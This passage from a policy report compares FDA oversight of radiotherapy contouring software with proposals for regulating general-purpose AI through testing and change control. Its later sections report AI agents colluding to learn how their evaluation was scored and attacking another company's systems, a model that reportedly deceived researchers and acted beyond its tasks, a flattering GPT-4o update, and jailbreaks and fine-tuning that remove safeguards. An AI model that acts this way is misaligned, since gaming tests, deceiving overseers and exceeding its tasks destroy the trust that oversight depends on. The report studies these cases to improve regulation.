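To avoid this problem, a hospital needs some contours that the software has not influenced. Mason and colleagues suggest that staff periodically contour by hand to reduce automation bias. If staff did this before seeing the software's contours, the hospital could also use theirs to score the software. At the Beijing oncologists' pace of 41 minutes per patient, contouring one patient a week would take about 36 hours a year. That sample should reveal a large change in average performance, though probably not a rare gross failure.

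Hospitals could also test the reviewers by putting known errors into practice cases, kept separate from real treatment plans, and measuring how much of each error staff remove. The Eindhoven and London teams both suggest tracking results for individual users. A departmental average could easily hide a change like the one in the Cyprus radiographer's editing.

Software can also predict which contours are likely to be poor. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023) describes a system for contours of parts of the heart. The researchers measured how well a segmentation network performed, then used the results to train a second model that predicts the network's performance on a new scan. The second model doesn't need clinicians' edits or access to the network's inner workings. A hospital could use the prediction to warn a reviewer before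 the review begins. However, the second model may also be unreliable on scans unlike those it was trained on, and warnings matter most for those scans.

For target volumes, *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* (De Biase, Sijtsema and colleagues, 2024) recommends monitoring the dose and patients' outcomes as well as the shape of the contours. Outcomes take much longer to collect, but they do not depend on whether a reviewer noticed an error.

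Reviewers also need to know what a good contour looks like. Nearly half of respondents to the German-language survey by Vorbach and colleagues feared the software would weaken trainee doctors' understanding of anatomy on cross-sectional scans. The London hospital still makes staff learn to contour by hand before they use the software.

### Adverse event reports and recalls

Regulators learn about problems after release mainly from reports of harm and malfunctions. Makers must generally report if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The FDA reminds them of their reporting duty in its clearance letters. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes reports in its MAUDE database and lists recalls in a separate one. A recall need not remove a product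 from use, and for software it often consists of a warning and a fix.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023) records a fault in the use of automatic contours. If staff used certain tools on a contour from RayStation's network, for example to expand it or combine it with another, the resulting structure was wrong. A clinician who relied on the dose to that structure could have approved an unsuitable plan. RaySearch emailed customers in January 2021 to explain how to avoid the fault, and later corrected it. The record lists five affected systems in four US states. The FDA did not post it until June 2023.

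This fault suited the recall system because it was a definite bug, so RaySearch could identify the cause, list the affected versions and tell every customer what to do. A poor contour seldom fits that pattern. Suppose the software outlines half a kidney and a clinician corrects it in a minute. The patient is not harmed, and the maker's instructions say that contours need review, so the clinician has little reason to report the error. Neither the maker nor the FDA hears about it, and other hospitals get no warning.

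If nobody corrects a faulty contour, the error may never be reported. Radiation damage can take months or years to appear, and patients can have side effects even after accurate treatment, so doctors may never connect an injury with a contour. The lack of reported adverse events, which reassured NICE's committee, is therefore compatible with software that often makes mistakes.

Some faults do reach makers informally. In one two-month period of the London audit, the software outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients. The hospital told MVision, but it had found the pattern only because it ran an audit.

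Recalls are uncommon among AI devices of all kinds. Makers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised devices (4.8%), according to *From model failure to system harm*. It also cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. The small share of near misses suggests people seldom file a report when they catch an error in time.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* links 12 recalled devices to problems with how people used the software, the most common type of problem. Faults in the software's operation affected 11 devices, and unexpected output affected 10. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without clinical performance studies, but the numbers are too small to show that more testing would have prevented recalls. These figures are not failure rates, because the databases do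 not record how often hospitals used each device without a problem.

MAUDE covers every type of medical device, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well it captures problems particular to AI. Adverse event reports suit single events, such as a pump stopping, but they may miss drift, which is a small change across hundreds of patients. Individual cases need not look unusual.

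In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what data to collect, how to detect drift and when to respond. The request did not create any new duties for makers.

In Europe, Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk AI systems and keep their logs, if contouring software is still covered when the rules take effect in August 2028. The Eindhoven team notes that building and running a monitoring system takes a hospital a lot of time, and that suppliers could arguably provide one instead. The team's system needs only about 3 MB per patient, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Makers could also pool monitoring records from many hospitals, but they would still need some contours drawn without the software's help to interpret a fall in how much clinicians edit its output.

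## Whether pre-market testing transfers to general-purpose AI

Contouring suits pre-market testing unusually well. As Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, point out, most cleared radiotherapy AI does bounded tasks, where makers can measure performance objectively and people can easily oversee the results. Six conditions make the tests informative:

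1. The maker states what the software is for.
2. Testers can measure how close an output is to a right answer.
3. The test cases resemble the cases the software will meet in use.
4. A person can check each output before it does harm.
5. An error harms one patient at a time.
6. The software does not react to being tested.

### A stated use and a right answer

A contouring network can only label voxels, so testers know what to test. A large language model accepts any text, and the same model can draft a contract, write a program or suggest a diagnosis. Its developer can publish a list of approved uses, but the model can still do tasks that aren't on it.

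The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, concluded that FDA-style checks work best on a finished application. It saw "potentially intractable challenges" in applying them to a foundation model, a broadly trained model on which companies build products, because testers would have to identify every possible harm in advance.

Stating a use does not always confine a product to it either, as the MHRA found with TORTUS's clinical notes.

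Testing is also harder when there is no agreed right answer. Experts disagree about contours, but a program can still calculate the distance between two outlines. Code written by a general-purpose model is just as easy to score if it has to pass a set of tests. Advice to someone with chest pain is much harder to score. Telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home could be fatal, but sending every patient to the emergency department also does harm.

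The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency suggested comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with what a median clinician would do. A language model could grade the answers if it was independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Automated grading would make large tests affordable, but the grader's mistakes would affect the results, so people would still need to check a sample of its grades.

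### Test cases that resemble use

Testers can estimate how often software will fail only if their test cases come from the same mix as the cases it will be used on. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to fall below 5%, n has to be about 3/p. A test with no gross failures on 579 scans, the size of Siemens's CT test, would rule out a failure rate above about 0.5%. A department that contours 300 patients a year would then average no more than one or two failures a year.

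Suppose a language model answers 10 million requests a day. If it failed seriously on one request in a million, it would do so ten times a day. Ruling out that failure rate would take about 3 million tests without a serious failure.

Computers can run that many tests. The harder problem is that nobody knows the mix of future requests, and some users will look for failures on purpose. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of what will happen when someone tries thousands of wordings until one causes a failure.

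Test questions can also leak into the training data. MIM could track every scan to keep its test set separate, but a company that builds a product on another developer's language model usually cannot see that model's training data. A high score on a public test may therefore partly come from memorized answers. The FDA's discussion paper lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks, according to Innolitics.

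Even narrow models can perform poorly in practice when the test data differ from real use. Zhu and colleagues cite a sepsis prediction program from Epic, an American maker of hospital records software. The program did well on curated historical records, but in independent hospital tests it missed many cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raised too many false alarms.

### Checking outputs and containing harm

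A clinician sees each contour before the patient receives any radiation, although physicians in the Essen study left most of an error uncorrected. A doctor can check a language model's draft letter in much the same way. Review is weaker if the reader is a patient, who may not know enough to recognise bad advice about insulin. Review gives no protection if an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, acts before anyone checks what it is about to do.

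According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA's discussion paper proposes placing each function on a grid based on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The proposed tests for agents include checking whether the system stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

Contouring errors also stay contained. A faulty version may produce the same bad contour at every hospital that uses it, but each contour affects one patient, and a hospital can stop using the software once staff notice the fault. A fault in a widely used language model can reach every product built on it at once. Some outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, can harm people who have never used the model.

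When one failure could affect thousands of people, the number of failures per request is a poor measure of risk. Partly for this reason, the AI Now Institute suggested that financial regulation, which has rules on systemic risk, might be a better guide for foundation models than FDA regulation.

### Systems that react to tests

A contouring network processes stored test scans and new patients' scans in the same way, and it cannot detect which kind it has received. AI agents can look for such information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the independent evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents under evaluation had worked together to learn how the test was scored, and had attacked another company's systems, apparently for that purpose.

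Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so the incident does not show how often agents behave this way in ordinary tests. But it does undermine the assumption, behind every test of contouring software, that a good score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. An agent that knows how testers score it may score well without having the ability or good behaviour being tested. Running more tests would not solve this, because the same behaviour could distort all of them.

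Checking the records afterwards is also difficult. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Proposals to approve advanced AI the way the FDA approves medical products predate most of this evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined how the FDA's approach could inform oversight of foundation models. Under the principle in its title, the developer must prove that a model is safe before selling it.

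Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined "approval regulation", in which a government requires a minimum amount of testing and grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They thought a simple copy of the FDA would suit the most advanced models poorly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying one system. They also thought better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

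*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation, but it also lists measures they should pursue before applying it to frontier models, the most advanced ones.

Some later proposals would start checks before a product's release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that developers should have to make their case for safety before development begins, and that American law would allow this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing requirements gradually. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, would later have to submit risk assessments before starting them, and might eventually need permission.

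The incident at OpenAI supports checking general-purpose AI early, since the agents did their damage during a test and some ran on an internal model. Approval at public release would have come too late to prevent the damage. A contouring network cannot hurt anyone while its maker tests it on stored scans, so the FDA has no comparable reason to supervise its training.

In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also called for an FDA-style approval system, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). He compared AI with new drugs, which cost about a billion dollars to take through the FDA's process, and said AI companies should face at least the same requirement, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026).

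The FDA has several standards, so a law that required "FDA-style approval" would be ambiguous. A drug company normally has to run trials in patients, while makers of contouring software needed only to test it on stored scans and compare it with an older product. Even drug trials test a product for particular conditions, so copying the stricter route would not settle what to test in a model with no fixed use.

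### The case against

The White House has objected mainly to cost and delay. "There will not be an FDA for AI," its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times in July 2026. He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of AI progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Delay can do harm, since a safer model may be among those waiting for approval. But this objection doesn't address whether the tests would be any good.

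The US government has also moved closer to approval than Krishnan's statement suggests. According to Cameron (2026), a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. PYMNTS reports that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest Mythos model and paused an OpenAI launch weeks before the interview.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. This makes it less transparent than the 510(k) route, which has published summaries.

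Another possibility is a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under a federal agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes this as an option the industry and the administration could soon agree on. Such a body might hire specialists and revise its tests faster than a government agency, but it would not make a language model's future uses easier to predict.

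A more serious objection is that approval could give false reassurance. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. If an unsafe model can pass, a licence may lead customers to relax their own checks. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that without it, developers would often decide alone whether to release a model, using the same imperfect tests. That reply justifies letting a regulator see the evidence and stop a release, but not treating a pass as proof of safety.

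### Equivalence to an earlier model

The 510(k) comparison with a predicate would be an especially poor standard for foundation models. If nobody has shown that the earlier model is safe, finding the new one equivalent shows only that the risk has not changed much. Medical devices had a similar problem at the start. When Congress gave the FDA broad powers over devices in 1976, it let makers use devices already on sale as predicates, although most had never gone through FDA review.

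If today's AI models served as the first predicates, they would have the same weakness, because developers did not have to prove them safe to a regulator before release. Later makers of contouring software could at least test against experts' contours as well as older software, because experts could do the task themselves, but no expert can provide a reference answer for everything a language model does.

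An equivalence test also checks only for a decline in performance. That makes sense for contouring, because a more accurate kidney contour is not more dangerous. But a language model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful both to people who fix those flaws and to attackers. It could pass every non-inferiority test and still be more dangerous than its predecessor, so a regulator would need limits on dangerous abilities as well as minimum scores for useful ones.

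### Clearing a general model for one use

The FDA avoids some of these problems by clearing a product for a particular medical use, whatever model it uses. In September 2026 the American company DeepHealth announced clearance of Chest XRay, which uses a foundation model trained on large numbers of chest X-rays. The clearance covers finding and marking four categories of abnormality, including lung nodules and air or fluid around the lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). European customers already use the same model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

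The company's announcement does not list the tests the FDA reviewed. But a 510(k) clears a device for its stated use, so this clearance applies to the finished product and those four categories. It does not certify the foundation model for anything else DeepHealth may build on it. The company expects the model to speed up work on further findings, each of which would need its own evidence.

Chest XRay is also much narrower than a language model, although both are called "foundation models". It takes in chest X-rays and marks suspected abnormalities on them, so a user cannot get it to do a different task by asking.

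UpDoc, an app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, is closer to general-purpose AI than contouring software is. It gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a plan from their healthcare provider, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that patients talk or type to a language model while a fixed algorithm works out the dose, and that the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators.

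The design makes the most dangerous part, the dose calculation, easy to test because the algorithm gives a predictable dose for each set of inputs. The comparison with dose calculators is less helpful for assessing the conversation. Calculators don't converse with patients, so they provide no standard for how often the language model may misinterpret a patient or answer an unrelated medical question. The algorithm could also calculate correctly but give the wrong dose if the language model transcribes a spoken number incorrectly.

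In both products, the design restricts what the model can do. A label telling users not to ask a chatbot for a diagnosis would be a much weaker restriction.

### What the FDA would test

The FDA has been working on this question publicly since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met to discuss generative AI devices. In its briefing for that meeting, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate these devices. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive.

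According to Innolitics, the August 2026 discussion paper proposes that the FDA evaluate the final device as users receive it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's design, training data and known weaknesses, and device makers could refer to it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

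This division of work follows the AI Now Institute's advice to test applications, but it depends on information that the model developer may not want to share. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose it. AI Now wanted documentation of base models to be mandatory.

The agency borrows its approach to testing from the way medicine assesses doctors, who are not tested on every case they might meet. A device would similarly face sample tests of safety, clinical skill, reliability across situations and, for agents, the ability to act within limits. Makers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software processes real cases but clinicians do not see its output. This gives testers a realistic mix of cases and may also make it harder for the software to tell a test from ordinary use.

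The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners have long experience of how people who pass medical exams later practise. A language model may answer a difficult question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. The FDA's proposed tests therefore include rewordings, repeated runs and long conversations, but it is uncertain how far good results on a sample extend to untested cases.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects to the idea of general competence. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under the intended conditions of use. This partly agrees with the FDA's approach, which would also choose tests according to the device's intended use. The Chamber's version is closer to what has worked for contouring, and it makes clearer which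 tasks a pass covers.

Neither version settles what the pass marks should be. Lenz (2026) points out in the legal commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss how makers should set the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. Makers of contouring software had the same freedom, and some set very low standards.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. Contouring gives it good reason for caution, because monitoring based on clinicians' edits can miss a decline in the software's performance.

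None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not set out what evidence future submissions will need. The agency received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*) and plans to draft guidance over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

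### Which elements transfer

For a foundation model with no single use, capability tests can replace some accuracy tests. Testers try to find the limits of what a model can do, for example by checking whether it can break into a well-defended computer network. If it cannot do so even with expert help, a regulator does not need to predict every way a user might ask it to.

If a model does have a dangerous ability, its developer needs another argument for releasing it. The developer could make that argument in a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Nuclear power plants already need one. An AI developer might argue that access controls keep most users from using the ability and that monitoring would detect misuse by the rest, and would have to support each claim separately.

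Both substitutes can fail if a system reacts to being tested. If a model concealed an ability, a claim that it lacked that ability would be false. A strong safety case therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as trials in which testers instruct a model to evade the monitoring and measure how often it succeeds.

| Element of contouring tests | Product with one narrow use | Foundation model |
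|---|---|---|
| Pass marks set before testing | Transfers | Transfers |
| Public summary of the results | Transfers | Transfers, except for details that would help attackers |
| Test data kept out of training | Transfers if the model's developer cooperates | Needs new, secret test questions |
| Scores against experts' answers | Transfers for measurable outputs; free text needs a panel of clinicians | Needs capability tests |
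| Intended use as the limit on testing | Transfers if the design enforces it | Fails; needs a safety case |
| Human review of every output | Transfers if a qualified person has time to check | Fails for agents; needs limits on what they can do unsupervised |
| Failure rate from sample cases | Transfers if the cases resemble use | Fails if users search for failures or the model reacts to tests |
| Equivalence to an earlier product | Useful only if the earlier product had the same function and good evidence | Fails as proof of safety |

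## Whether locking and change control transfer to frequently updated AI

A maker of contouring software can lock its product by freezing one network and the routines around it. A public language model has more parts, different people control them, and some of them change daily.

### What there is to lock

The weights are the easiest part of an AI system to lock. Developers usually give each version of a model its own name in their API, the connection through which customers' software sends requests. OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one version, while "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version the company currently recommends. A customer who uses the dated name can test a newer version before switching to it, much as a hospital would with an update to its contouring software.

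Customers cannot stay on an old version forever, because developers eventually retire it. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. People who use a chatbot app have less control. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

| Part | Who changes it | Does it have dated versions? | Can a customer pin it? |
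|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Usually, in the API | Yes in the API, until retirement; seldom in apps |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Developer in its own apps, customer in the API | Some developers publish theirs with dates | Only the customer's own |
| Filters and limits on accounts | Developer | Rarely | No |
| Tools, such as web search | Developer, customer and outside websites | Rarely | Only the customer's own |
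| Memory (notes kept about a user) | Changes as the person uses the app | No | No, but users can often switch it off |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on a customer's data) | Customer | Yes, tied to one version of the model | Yes, until that version retires |
| Software that runs the model | Developer | No | No |

Changes to other parts of an AI system can matter as much as new weights. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours in the code around the language model, and said the model itself was not the cause.

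Filters can also differ between customers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users flagged by OpenAI as high risk. Two people using the same version may therefore get different answers, and a customer's tests show only how the model responds to that customer's account.

Tools can make a fixed model more capable. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of AI agents for medical imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that connecting an agent to another specialist program or archive often improves it more than further fine-tuning does for the same effort. An agent that gains access to a hospital's prescribing system can do harm it could not do before, even though its weights are the same.

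Fine-tuning can undo safeguards that the developer has tested. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023).

Even with all of these parts fixed, a language model may not count as a locked algorithm, because its output for the same input can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) sent an open model the same request 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The computer groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, which changes how it rounds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word and everything after it. Regression tests therefore have to compare rates over many requests, whereas a hospital can compare two contours directly.

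The software that runs a model can also have faults. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

A developer could still record which version of each part was running at a given time. The system would keep changing, but an investigator could find out what had changed before a failure.

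### A trial plan for a routine update

Suppose a developer wants a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for monthly updates to a language model. The developer will retrain the model on newer data and corrected answers but won't replace the underlying model or add tools.

| Field | Possible entry | Can the developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Better refusal of harmful requests; fewer refusals of harmless ones; newer facts | The training methods, yes; all their effects, no |
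| Test for each change | Fixed sets of harmful and harmless requests, coding tasks and factual questions | Yes, for behaviour that someone has thought to test |
| Floor | Scores of the first version reviewed | Yes |
| Comparison with last release | Non-inferiority on every set | Yes |
| Notice to users | A new version name, test results and 90 days' access to the old version | Yes |
| Trigger for new review | Any listed dangerous ability above a set level | Only for listed abilities |

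Refusal of harmful requests is relatively easy to measure. OpenAI tested two models on a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, in this case to get help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which is the same kind of regression test that a hospital runs.

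AI developers can run far more of these tests than makers of contouring software can, so they can use tighter margins. Suppose the last release refused 91.5% of harmful requests, the new one refuses 90.5%, and the plan allows a loss of less than 2 percentage points. With 1,000 requests to each version, the formula MIM used for its contours gives a lower bound of −3.1 points for the change, and the new version fails. With 10,000 requests to each, the lower bound is −1.7 points, and it passes.

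A model that refused everything would meet the floor with a score of 100%, so the plan also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests. The refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 wordings would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are not independent in practice, but the example shows why the plan should also test repeated attempts by the same person.

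Comparing each release with the last one is straightforward, and a fixed performance floor guards against the cumulative decline that a contouring PCCP can allow. The main difficulty is the number of tests. A developer that ran 200 tests for a decline, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would get about ten alarms even if the model had not declined. The plan therefore has to state in advance which declines block a release and which only require further review.

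### Abilities that nobody listed

An FDA reviewer can judge a plan to retrain a prostate contouring network because the new network will still only outline a prostate. This kind of plan doesn't work for a new language model, because nobody can say in advance everything the model will be able to do.

AI abilities can appear abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while the two newer models did so in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that a fault in the testing equipment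 stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference. Twelve successes in 12 runs are hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 78%. But the result does not show that the public could use these models to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

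The testers at AISI had also expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A test made of many smaller tasks showed a more gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). An attack on a whole network needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the attack. If an attack had 30 independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 85% to 99% would raise the chance of completing it from under 1% to 74%. Tests of single steps might therefore give some warning, but only to someone who knew which steps mattered and how reliable each had to be.

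A model can also change substantially while keeping the same name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network. The earlier one succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later one in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least that large in the later version's favour would arise by chance nearly one time in five. But the later checkpoint also got through a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

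Zero Energy could have served as a trigger in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). If any success had required a regulator's review, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered one. Such a rule is a useful safeguard, but it gives up the main advantage of a PCCP, because the regulator would learn of the new ability only after training and would then have to begin an ordinary review. Zero Energy is also of little further use as a trigger, since a model that always succeeds cannot show any more improvement.

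Developers already use triggers of this kind. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. "Many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, so the plan has to specify what happens when it is unclear whether a model has reached the level.

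In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on a danger that the developer cannot rule out follows the same logic as a non-inferiority test, and a change plan could require developers to do so.

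### GPT-4o, April 2025

The trial plan can be checked against a routine update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The FDA expects makers to consider interactions like this between changes in the impact assessment of a PCCP.

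The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The company released the version based on the other results.

MIM's rule for contours had the same weakness, since it accepted the optic chiasm contours despite poor user ratings. In both cases, people who looked at the output had doubts, but the release rule allowed other measures to outweigh those doubts. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for flattery to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

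The trial plan would have caught this update only if it had included a test for flattery. OpenAI could have written one in April 2025, because it already knew of the hazard. The plan's rule on notice would also have helped, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

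In September 2026, OpenAI's checks stopped a release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

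OpenAI did what a PCCP requires when a version fails its tests, and it bore the commercial cost. But it set the standard itself, without a regulator's prior agreement. Outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a competitor had been about to release a better model.

The version number also made OpenAI's change look smaller than it was. Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement on GPT-6, especially at working without human help. A plan for routine updates should exclude such a change, because human supervision is one of the safeguards assumed in the earlier tests. Developers choose their own version numbers, so regulators would have to define a routine update by what the system can do and how closely people supervise it.

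The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 also depended on the model misbehaving where researchers could see it. A more capable model that behaved well only during testing could have passed them.

### Existing rules on changes

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

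The Act does not require a developer to get approval for each update. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model that its developer changes after the main training run still counts as the same model. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would therefore not have counted as a new model. A customer who fine-tunes a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a customer could make a model far less safe while staying well below that threshold. The FDA's test is vaguer, but it rightly depends on whether a change could significantly affect safety.

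The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to change control. Developers that sign it must update their safety report on a model if a change seriously undermines their earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Further training or new tools can be such a change. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. As with a 510(k), the developer first judges whether a change is large enough to require an update.

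The code also contains a version of the predicate. A developer can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on tests relevant to the danger. Unlike a non-inferiority test for contours, which limits how much worse a product can be, this rule limits how much more capable it can be. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra could not have used GPT-5.6 Sol as its reference model for cyberattacks.

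The US federal framework, which provides up to 30 days of access before release, is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers an update such as GPT-6.1 or only a new generation. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but it does not require them to wait for approval.

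Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The commitments include internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and the government has considered making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits could check whether a company followed its own change plan, but they would be less useful if the plan had no pass marks.

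### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a different kind of control. He sets out principles for a law that would require developers to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. The law would also require outside testing and evaluators with access similar to employees'.

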